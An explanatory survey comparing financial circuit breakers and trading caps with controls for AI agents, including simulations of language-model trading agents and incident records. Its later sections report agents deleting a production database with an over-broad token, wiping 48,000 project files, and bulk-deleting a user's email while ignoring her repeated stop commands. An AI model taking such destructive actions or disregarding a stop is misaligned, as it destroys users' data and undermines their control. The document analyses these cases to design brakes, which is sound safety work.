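Limit Up-Limit Down had its hardest test on the morning of 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after falls in other countries. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 pauses, all in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of assets and trade like a share. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* gives a more plausible estimate of over 1,000 fund pauses, about 85 per cent of the day's total. If that estimate is right, trading in each affected product paused about three times on average.

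Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses followed a surge in trading and a withdrawal of the orders that normally keep prices steady. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. The design of the pause rule also contributed. When a security had no trade in the opening auction, the exchanges centred its price band on the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. According to the exchanges' analysis, cited in a document published by the SEC, this midpoint was often skewed, and most halts occurred in securities without an opening trade.

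Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $38 a share, but in the confusion of the opening the best buyer offers $20 and the best seller asks $40. Even a 10 per cent band around the $30 midpoint would run only from $27 to $33, so the rule would block a trade at the correct price and could pause the fund repeatedly as its price recovered. In July 2016, the exchanges changed how they set the starting price.

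A circuit breaker for an AI agent could fail in the same way. If it compares today's deletions with an average that includes a week when the agent was switched off, an ordinary day's work will look like a runaway process, and the breaker will trip again every time someone restarts the agent.

### The market-wide halts of March 2020

A separate rule halts all US stock exchanges for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous close. Unlike the pause in 2010, this gives people time to read the news and talk to colleagues. According to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* (2020), the market-wide circuit breaker had tripped only once before 2020, in October 1997. It tripped on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

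*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared affected and unaffected trading around the four halts. Just after the market reopened, prices were more volatile and trading was more expensive, but people also traded more and bought more of the stocks that had fallen most. The study concludes that, overall, the halts helped stabilise the market. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed.

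Four halts in one month are a small sample from a single crisis. They provide little evidence about catching errors, because investors had good reason to think companies had lost value. Hui Chen, a finance professor quoted by MIT Sloan, asked whether it was necessary to pause the market so often during such a fundamental shock. If prices were falling for good reasons, the halts were false halts in the sense used for agents, although they may still have helped people trade more sensibly.

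### The magnet effect

A halt can also encourage the rush it is supposed to prevent. Suppose an investor has bought shares with borrowed money and plans to sell some if prices fall 8 per cent. If trading will stop at 7 per cent, she has to sell earlier or risk being unable to sell while her losses grow. Other investors make the same calculation, and their selling pushes the price towards the threshold, which gives the rest more reason to hurry. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

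Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived the effect from a model in which investors know the rule and plan around it. As the market approaches the threshold, volatility rises sharply, large falls become more likely than large gains, and trading surges, all of which make a halt more likely. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), the breaker also tends to lower share prices in general. Investors as a whole may lose if they trade mainly to share risks, since a halt prevents useful trades, but they may gain if they trade mainly out of irrational speculation, since it then prevents harmful ones.

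China's stock market circuit breaker of January 2016 is the best-known example of one that seemed to make matters worse. A fall of 5 per cent in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. After the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next morning. According to MIT Sloan, the breaker tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it.

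Wang, Kim and colleagues found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. This is strong evidence against this design but weaker evidence against halts in general, because the two thresholds were so close together and individual investors dominate the Chinese market.

The evidence from other markets is mixed. Chen and colleagues say that their data support the model, and Hautsch and Horvath measured higher volatility before pauses, which also fits it. The World Federation of Exchanges found that in March 2020 traders instead tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. A market that has already fallen 6 per cent is likely to be volatile with or without a breaker, so higher volatility near the threshold does not by itself show a magnet effect.

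Studies of price limits, which forbid trades beyond a certain price, are also inconclusive. *On commodity price limits* examined more than 5,000 cases of prices reaching their limits in 12 commodity futures markets over 25 years, and found evidence against the idea that speculation declines afterwards. Hautsch and Horvath, however, cite Brogaard and Roshak's finding that single-stock pauses made extreme price moves smaller, although prices then tended to react too little to events. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes circuit breakers as the standard tool against runs on a market, but says they are still poorly understood.

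The magnet effect requires participants who expect the limit and gain by acting before it. An agent that deletes customer records has no such motive if it does not know that a circuit breaker exists. But if several agents share a daily quota of database changes, and their users know this, each user has a reason to start early to secure part of the quota. A firm can avoid most of this problem by giving each task its own budget. Researchers have begun to test how language models trading in simulated markets behave under halts.

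### Speed bumps between machines

Some exchanges also delay orders during normal trading. IEX, an American stock exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a light, roughly 700 times as long, so nobody can use the delay to reconsider a trade.

The delay is meant to give IEX time to update certain orders before fast traders can trade against them at an old price. Suppose that a share's price rises from $10.00 to $10.05 on other exchanges. A seller's order on IEX may still offer the share at $10.00 for a moment, and a very fast trader can try to buy it before that order changes. If the seller's order is one that IEX updates automatically, IEX can change its price while the fast trader's order is delayed.

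Kirilenko and colleagues found a pattern in the E-mini market consistent with this kind of race. In the three days before the Flash Crash, when the most active traders were net buyers in a given second, the price rose in the following second and stayed higher for the next 20.

An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would trade against an existing offer, but lets the trader who posted that offer change or cancel it immediately. This protects traders who post prices, but critics object that it lets them advertise prices and withdraw them when someone tries to accept. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and executes them together at one price, so arriving a microsecond earlier brings no advantage.

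These designs may make trading fairer or cheaper, but their success or failure is almost no evidence of whether delays help people catch errors. The asymmetric version does offer a useful idea for agents, which is to delay actions but not cancellations. If an agent's deletions wait in a queue for a minute, a command to stop them should take effect immediately.

### Knight Capital, where nothing capped the orders

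On 1 August 2012, a software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how it happened.

Knight's system split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function, unused since 2003, used to count the shares bought or sold and stop when the customer's order was complete. In effect, each order had its own action budget. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on only seven of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, a setting meant for the new software activated the old function on the eighth server. Without the counter, the function kept sending orders to exchanges after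 the customers' orders had been filled.

More time alone would not have saved the firm. From about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account but could not quickly tell where they came from, and the system kept trading while they investigated. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the same fault on those servers.

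A hard cap would have stopped the orders much faster. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. By the end, the firm had bought unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion and owed other shares worth about $3.15 billion. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

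Such a low cap might have caused false halts, since the account also held positions from other sources. But even a cap of $100 million would have tripped within a minute at the same steady rate. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it, a check that the SEC said was missing. An agent's harness could make the same comparison. If a user asks for one refund and the agent has issued three, the harness can stop the agent even if the cause of the extra refunds is unknown.

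### Citigroup, where some of the caps held

Nearly ten years later, on 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London made a typing error that several hard limits partly contained. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the field for value. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

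The trader did check the basket's size, but a price feed was down, so the program multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1. The field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, which seemed right. The program then displayed 711 warnings in a single box, with only the first 18 visible. The trader could not override the warnings that reported hard blocks, but overrode all the others with one click, without scrolling down. A final box showed the remaining total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

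The table follows the basket through Citigroup's controls.

| Stage | Value of orders left |
|---|---|
| Basket entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| After hard blocks on individual orders | $196 billion |
| After the trading system rejected seven more orders | $189 billion |
| Never suspended during trading | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped orders worth $248 billion, while the warnings that the trader could override stopped none. Both acted on the same mistake within the same minute, which makes the comparison particularly clear. But the hard blocks only limited each individual order to $2 billion, so a basket of 349 orders could reach $698 billion without being blocked. Citigroup's New York desk had a $4 billion cap on the value of a whole basket, and the FCA concluded that the same cap in London would have prevented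 the incident.

Slow execution prevented more of the remaining harm than any person did. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sale over the day, so it had sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion after 14 minutes. Citigroup's monitoring staff did not stop the sale. The usual team was on leave, its replacement did not escalate the alerts, and another team did not send an e-mail until about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

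The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, about ten minutes after trading began, when a different screen showed the desk's exposure growing. A ten-minute cancellation window before the first sale might not have helped, because there would have been no unexpected position to notice. Because the order executed gradually, the trader had both time to catch the mistake and evidence of it. An agent that has to delete 3,000 accounts could similarly delete 20 and wait, so that the first complaint from a live customer arrives before it deletes the rest. This works only if a few mistakes are tolerable and their effects show up quickly.

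Cancelling the sale took several attempts, and trading continued for about three and a half minutes after the trader looked at the exposure screen. The mistake cost Citigroup $48 million, and a broad index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes. The firm also paid fines of £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which explained its penalty in a separate *Final Notice* (2024).

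### What trading firms must cap

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires any broker with direct access to a market to check orders before they reach an exchange. The broker's controls must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders with an implausible price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

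Knight was the first firm penalised under the rule, and paid $12 million (SEC, 2013). The rule does not specifically require a kill switch, but the SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when technicians should disconnect a faulty system. A broker can therefore hardly comply without a way to disconnect one.

Since 2018, the European Union's standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, has required firms to limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send to an exchange. Firms must have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders, and their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. Firms must also cap how many times a trading strategy can run repeatedly. When the strategy reaches the cap, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. For an AI agent, this would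 be an action budget followed by an approval gate.

Both rules let firms set most of the numbers themselves, so a limit can meet the requirement and still be too loose to help. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made prices unstable. Nobody reviewed the change for more than two years, and the FCA found that the old setting would have reduced the sales in May 2022. A firm that temporarily raises an agent's budget for a large job should therefore give the new limit an expiry date.

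There is no good measure of how many errors these caps prevent each year. Regulators publish detailed accounts of expensive failures, but a mistaken order that a cap stops may be recorded only in a firm's log. The Knight and Citigroup cases show how particular controls behaved when something went wrong, but they can't be used to calculate the share of errors that such controls catch.

After its mistake, Citigroup cut its limit on individual orders from $2 billion to $250 million and added a $4 billion cap on baskets in London. That cap is about 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to trade. If the trader had typed one extra zero and entered a $580 million basket, the cap would not have blocked it, and the firm would have had to rely on its other limits or on someone reading a warning.

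## Simulated markets of AI trading agents

Researchers can simulate the same market crash many times, with and without a halt and with faster or slower traders. They can't rerun the real Flash Crash to see whether prices would have recovered without CME's five-second pause. Wang and Saxena (2026) ran such simulations in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, using agents that trade the way language models do.

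### How the models traded

Wang and Saxena first recorded whether three models with 300 shares would buy, sell or hold. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none of them a leading model by late 2026. The researchers gave each model 108 market descriptions, three times each. The descriptions varied the company, the price change over the last five minutes and whether the holding was already losing money. Half included an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts.

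When shown the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time, nearly always the whole holding. Without it, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold 89 per cent of the time after a 6 per cent fall if it was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

All three also sold everything in response to a real hoax, the fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes in 2000. But Luna nearly always held when shown two other hoaxes that had moved markets, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation. A model's caution about one false story therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to another.

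### One simulated hour

The simulated market had one stock, with a true value of $100 a share. Value traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Up to 800 agents held 300 shares each and made a decision every 240 seconds, at staggered times. Wang and Saxena chose 240 seconds because TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, takes at least that long to decide. Each simulated agent bought or sold with the probabilities recorded for its model in a similar situation.

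One of three shocks began ten minutes into the hour. The fake headline lowered the price by only 0.1 per cent when there were no agents. A program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered it by 2.6 per cent, and one that sold 220,000 over five minutes caused a crash of 9.2 per cent, about as deep as the one in 2010.

The speed of selling matters more in this market than the number of shares. The price stops falling when value traders buy as fast as others sell, so roughly

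fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80.

The formula gives a fall of $2.50 for the smaller program, which sold 200 shares a second, and $9.17 for the larger one, which sold 733 a second. Both figures are close to the simulated results. Four hundred agents together hold 120,000 shares, as many as the smaller program sold. If they all sell within one 240-second cycle, they sell 500 shares a second, and the formula gives a fall of $6.25. The average fall after the headline was larger, at about 9.6 per cent, probably because each agent sold its whole holding in one order and some orders landed close together.

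Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a price fall of at least 5 per cent. The headline caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92 per cent with 200, and every run with 300 or more. DeepSeek agents also worsened crashes that began elsewhere, because they sold as the price fell. Luna agents ignored price changes and did not worsen these crashes.

The result held when Luna itself, rather than the recorded probabilities, determined each agent's decision during the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, as it had with the probabilities. The simulated share was thinly traded, and it took roughly ten times as many agents to crash a market ten times as deep.

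### Slowing agents down and spreading them out

The table shows what happened when 400 DeepSeek agents decided at different speeds.

| Time between an agent's decisions | Headline runs with a flash crash | Average depth of the 9.2% outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 100% | 35.9% |
| 120 seconds | 100% | 24.6% |
| 240 seconds | 100% | 17.3% |
| Different for each agent, 60 to 600 seconds | 13% | 13.3% |

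The outside crash was much shallower when agents made decisions more slowly. Agents that decide every minute sell sooner as prices fall, and value traders have less time to absorb one wave of sales before the next. This is the best evidence here for slowing agents that react to the effects of one another's actions.

Lengthening the agents' cycle from 60 to 240 seconds did not prevent the headline crash, because the value traders still could not absorb all the shares in that time. Giving each agent its own cycle prevented most of these crashes by spreading the orders out. The average cycle in that test was also longer, at 330 seconds, but this alone probably does not explain the improvement. 400 agents that all had a 330-second cycle would sell about as fast as 290 agents with a 240-second cycle, and 300 agents with a 240-second cycle crashed the market every time.

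Spreading the orders out raised the number of agents needed for a crash but did not rule crashes out. With 600 agents on different cycles, the headline crashed the market in 97 per cent of runs. Splitting each sale had a similar effect. When each agent divided its sale into four orders over one cycle, the headline no longer caused crashes with 200 agents, but it still crashed the market in every run with 400.

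A fixed enforced delay would probably not spread orders out, but random waits would. Suppose one alert leads 100 agents to restart the servers they manage. If each agent waits exactly a minute, all the servers still go down together. If each waits a random time between zero and an hour, someone can see the first few restarts fail and cancel the rest.

### A fast brake outside the model

Wang and Saxena then added an order freeze and loss limits. The freeze stopped the agents from placing orders for ten minutes when the price fell sharply within a minute. The threshold was three standard deviations of the price changes in a calm market. The loss limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3 per cent of the value of a full holding. Neither control required a call to the model. Wang and Saxena also simulated the Limit Up-Limit Down pause that US exchanges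 use for large stocks.

| Control, with 400 DeepSeek agents | Fake headline | Smaller selling program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Each figure is the average of the largest falls in price. The order freeze almost eliminated the agents' effect on all three shocks, because it stopped most of their sales after the first sharp drop. The loss limits were less effective against the headline, because many agents sold before they had lost any money.

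The exchange pause never triggered in 300 headline runs across the three models. It compares the price with its average over the last five minutes, and the agents sold gradually enough that the average fell too. A breaker that compares an AI agent's deletions with the agent's recent activity could miss a steady increase for the same reason.

The effect of a limit also depends on what happens when an agent reaches it. Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limits with stop-loss orders, which sell an agent's shares after a 3 per cent loss instead of stopping the agent. In 400 of 450 runs, the price then fell by more than half, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. Likewise, a circuit breaker for other kinds of agent should not start a large automatic clean-up until someone has checked that it is safe.

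Slow agents were acceptable in this experiment, but there had to be a fast way to stop them. If an agent needs four minutes to decide, asking the same model whether to stop would take far too long. Yet Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading agents and found none described as having a halt that bypasses the model. Seven had published code, and none of that code enforced a loss limit outside the model.

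### What the brake cost

The order freeze also caused false halts. In an hour without any shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Gemini's average was higher because its purchases moved the price more. At ten minutes each, its halts could take up 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the averages to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With this higher threshold and the loss limits both on, the depth of every crash was still within 1.5 percentage points of what it was without agents.

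The two controls together cut the Gemini agents' trading in a calm hour from 9.8 to 4.1 per cent of their holdings. The cap of 300 shares caused the drop, because it equalled their starting position and so blocked every purchase. With a cap of 600, they traded as much as they had without controls, and the protection hardly changed. A cap set too low therefore reduced trading more than frequent halts did.

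The simulation probably understates what false halts cost. Its value traders always know what the share is worth and never run out of money, so the price soon recovers and a halted agent loses little by waiting. Wang and Saxena also tested a case where the bad news was real and the share's true value fell by 8 per cent. Without controls, the agents' sales pushed the price well below the new value, and their investors ended up worse off than if they had held their shares. The value traders knew the new value in that test too, but in a real market nobody knows it for certain, and an investor may be right to sell before others do.

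The agents also did not know a freeze was coming, because Wang and Saxena had recorded the models' decisions without mentioning one. The simulation therefore leaves out the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt, and cannot show whether language models would do the same if they knew the rule.

### Halts with rule-based traders

*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) compared two kinds of limit in a simulated market of 1,000 simple trading programs. For part of each run, 15 per cent of orders turned into mistaken sales at the best available price. The price limit raised any sell order below a set price to that price. The circuit breaker temporarily stopped all the programs from placing or cancelling orders.

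The price limit and the circuit breaker worked only if the price they allowed fell more slowly than the market. With limits too loose to have any effect, the price fell by about 2,050 points from its starting value of 10,000. When the permitted range was within 100 points of the price 10,000 time steps earlier, the fall was 315 points with either limit. When the range was based on the price only 2,000 steps earlier, the fall was 1,296 points with the price limit and 869 with the circuit breaker. The simulated exchange pause in Wang and Saxena's headline runs also failed because its reference price followed recent prices too closely.

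The price limit did worse in the last case because sell orders piled up at the lowest permitted price. When that price moved down, new orders piled up below the old ones, and together they kept the price from rising. Mizuta and Yagi tested this explanation by cancelling orders outside the range instead of moving them, and the price limit then did about as well as the circuit breaker in many settings. Actions queued behind an agent's rate limit could cause similar trouble. If an agent has queued 3,000 wrong deletions, someone has to clear the queue as well as fix the agent.

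In the simulation, the mistaken orders ended at a set time even if trading was halted, so the circuit breaker avoided some of them just by pausing the market. A real circuit breaker might not have this advantage. Knight Capital's fault, for example, would have resumed after any pause until someone repaired it. Mizuta and Yagi also prefer circuit breakers only when mistaken orders cause the price fall and the rule applies to individual stocks.

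### Proposals for whole economies of agents

Several researchers expect AI agents to trade much more than shares. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) compares markets of these agents with high-frequency trading, in which algorithms already act faster than people can respond. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose circuit breakers for these markets in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They are concerned that a network of specialised agents could develop abilities that no single agent has.

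Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group capturing most of a resource. The mildest tier of response would raise transaction costs or impose rate limits on particular fast-moving agents, and the most severe would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after an analysis of what had gone wrong. They also suggest a very small tax on each interaction to discourage agents from flooding others with offers or requests.

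*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends tiered breakers, along with mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. Its example is a market such as household energy, where a small price cut by one supplier could prompt many consumers' agents to switch to it. The supplier might then raise its price to cope with the demand, and the agents would all move to the next-cheapest supplier. The delays are meant to give suppliers, regulators and other agents time to respond.

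Wang and Saxena's results support automatic breakers that measure the combined effect of many agents, but give less support to the mildest tier, rate limits on unusually fast agents. In the main crash they report, each agent needed to place only one sell order, so a rate limit on individual agents would have caught none. Even an action budget of one order per agent would have allowed the crash.

They also give little support for pausing the whole system. The order freeze stopped only the AI agents, while the value traders kept buying. If nearly all the traders were AI agents, a freeze would stop the buyers as well as the sellers.

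The evidence for mandatory delays is mixed. Slower decisions made the outside crash shallower, but agents on a slower decision cycle also make fewer decisions, whereas a fixed delay only postpones each one. In the energy example, a one-hour delay would move the mass switch from nine o'clock to ten. By then some agents might be switching to a supplier that had already raised its price.

The delay would be more useful if someone could see the pending switches. A supplier that saw 50,000 of them could prepare, or a circuit breaker could count them and release them gradually. Wang and Saxena did not test this combination, but their simulated market would be a good place to try it, because a breaker could count the 400 pending sales before the first one moved the price.

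Firms are unlikely to adopt such limits alone. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks can make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones, which would then win business from them. A halt also has to work across platforms, because if only one marketplace halts, agents can take their orders to another, as traders in Procter & Gamble shares did in 2010. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that no standards body has yet brought platform operators together to arrange a joint halt. It is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's agents.

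## Incidents in which agents acted too fast or too much

Incident records show how agents fail in real use, but nobody can rerun an incident to see what a delay or a cap would have changed. The largest collection comes from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study of 695 incidents from the past decade in which a deployed agent failed in its dealings with people.

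### Where the 695 incidents came from

Wang and colleagues began with 3,754 records in two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which summarise press reports of AI failures. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, a tag that marks agents, and the words "agent" or "bot" in titles. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They checked the reports behind each one and dropped 255, mostly because the system was not an agent.

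Besides tool-using agents, the remaining incidents involve chatbots, voice assistants and a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot, so Wang and colleagues separated the incidents by autonomy. At low autonomy, the user takes part in everything the agent contributes. At high autonomy, the agent makes and carries out decisions itself, while the user only delegates, approves or watches. Two researchers who independently classified 139 incidents agreed almost perfectly on the level of autonomy.

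Wang and colleagues identified 12 kinds of failure, four of which bear directly on delays and caps.

| What went wrong | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
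| The people affected could not undo or repair the harm | 22 | 20 | 42 |

One incident can involve several of these failures, so the rows overlap. The first three rows together cover somewhere between 152 and 254 incidents.

The counts do not measure how often agents fail in use, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. The press is also more likely to report severe harm and incidents involving consumer products. As with trading errors, a mistake that a limit stopped in time would rarely appear in these repositories.

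The search also missed relevant incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records it had not selected and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of failure types is probably more reliable than the counts.

### What the counts imply for delays

The 60 incidents in which people saw a problem but had no time to stop it are weaker evidence for delays than they seem, because people often see a problem only because the action has already taken effect. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who was using Claude Code to update a website. Everything seemed normal to him until he realised that the agent had begun destroying the site's live environment, including a database with years of course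 data. He might not have suspected anything even with an extra minute before the first deletion.

A delay helps even less with errors that nobody notices. In one incident, an attacker reached the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and told it to move funds. The instructions waited in a queue, so someone could in principle have cancelled them, but nobody saw them until about $106,200 had left the wallet.

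The 42 failed stops and handovers show that people can recognise an error in time and still fail to stop it. The simple catch-rate formula counts every error recognised in time as stopped. If the stop works only four times in five, a 30-second window catches 31 per cent of errors instead of 39 per cent. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a program that sent technicians to faults kept sending them out by mistake while staff were trying to stop it. A daily cap on call-outs would have limited the cost even though the stop failed.

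Wang and colleagues could not estimate how many of the 695 incidents a cap would have limited. Neither repository records how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether there was an approval gate, or whether anyone could reverse the result. Some individual cases include these details. The judgments below about which limits would have helped in five of these cases are inferences, because nobody has tested the limits on the same events.

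### The database deleted in nine seconds

The founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost a production database in nine seconds when an AI agent deleted it. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it found a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume that held the live database.

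Railway, the cloud provider, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, far more than the work required. It sent Railway a single deletion request, which Railway's system ran immediately.

Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but only if they made it in the web dashboard. Agents usually use the API, the interface for software, where deletions were immediate and final. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April 2026, about two weeks before the PocketOS case made the news. A Railway employee confirmed in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

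Railway changed this within days of the PocketOS deletion. On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that, because of the incident, volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, because the agent's request had made PocketOS's backups appear to be gone.

A 48-hour window on the API would almost certainly have prevented the fear of permanent loss, and probably most of the 30-hour outage. PocketOS's customers could not reach their bookings, so the deletion was obvious long before the window would have closed. A one-minute cancellation window would probably not have helped, since nobody had a reason to watch a routine task that closely. A token that could not delete volumes would have blocked the request without any delay.

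Railway keeps separate backups at another site in case of disasters, and Mallett reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

### Why recoverable deletion works better than a short wait

*Recoverable deletion*, often called soft deletion, normally takes data out of use at once but keeps a copy for a fixed period. People can then notice that a database is missing while there is still time to restore it. With a cancellation window before the deletion, everything looks normal until the window closes, so the reviewer has to spot the mistake in a list of pending actions. Recoverable deletion also loses the agent almost no time, even if the copy is kept for two days, because the agent does not have to wait.

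Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", which avoids delaying the agent's harmless work.

Retaining deleted data causes some problems. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer could not reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted towards the account's storage limit. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the command had failed, and kept repeating it. An agent that checks its own work could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete the data. Railway could reduce this risk by returning a "deletion scheduled" status to the agent.

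A two-day window may also be too short. If an agent deletes an archive on a Friday evening, the window closes on Sunday evening, before most office workers return. Railway emails the customer a restoration link when a deletion enters the queue, which helps if someone reads it in time. PocketOS would have noticed the deletion without the email because its customers depended on the data every day.

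The method works only where the provider controls what the agent has changed. It cannot recall a payment or make someone forget a message.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from his working project in 103 seconds. The evidence is weaker than in the PocketOS case. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

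The fullest account is *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026). The developer had asked the agent to refresh a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing changes safely. The existing program could not do this, so the agent wrote a script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.

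According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The deletion also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent told him to stop and read its message because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

A limit on deleted files could have helped. The script deleted about 540 files a second, so a cap of 7,500 would have stopped it after roughly 14 seconds and saved at least 40,000 of the live files. The operating system or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) would have had to enforce the cap, because the harness could not detect individual deletions inside the script. A budget on tool calls would not have helped, because the agent needed only one call to run the script.

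A delay before the script ran would probably have helped little. A reviewer would have seen a reasonable-looking clean-up program, with no sign that some of the folders pointed to other locations. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that the developer had given the agent 11 related tasks and that the first ten had gone well, which would have given him little reason to read the eleventh more closely.

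A trial run that listed the files without deleting them would have been more useful. It would have listed more than seven times as many files as the mirror contained, and the harness could have blocked the deletion until someone explained the difference. The same check against an expected number would also suit the database agent with its closed accounts. For the mirror, the check would have required only a count of its files, so the developer would not have had to remember the number.

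A sandbox that let the script write only to the mirror could have prevented all of the loss, if it checked where each junction led. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox works on Windows only with WSL2, an additional Linux layer.

### The inbox and the failed stop

Unlike the other four cases, the Meta researcher whose agent deleted her email had noticed the problem. According to Wang and colleagues, she was an alignment director who saw the agent, OpenClaw, start deleting messages in bulk from her Gmail inbox. From her phone, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on until she got to her computer and shut down the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

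An action budget would probably have helped most. With a budget of 20 deletions, the agent could have deleted at most 20 of the user's emails, whether or not it obeyed her. A rate limit would also have helped, because she noticed the deletions quickly and most of the harm came afterwards. If she needed five minutes to reach the computer, a limit of ten deletions a minute would have allowed about 50 more deletions in that time.

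A cancellation window would have worked if its "cancel" button, ideally available on her phone, made the harness discard all pending deletions. If the button instead sent another message to the model, it could have failed in the same way as her stop commands.

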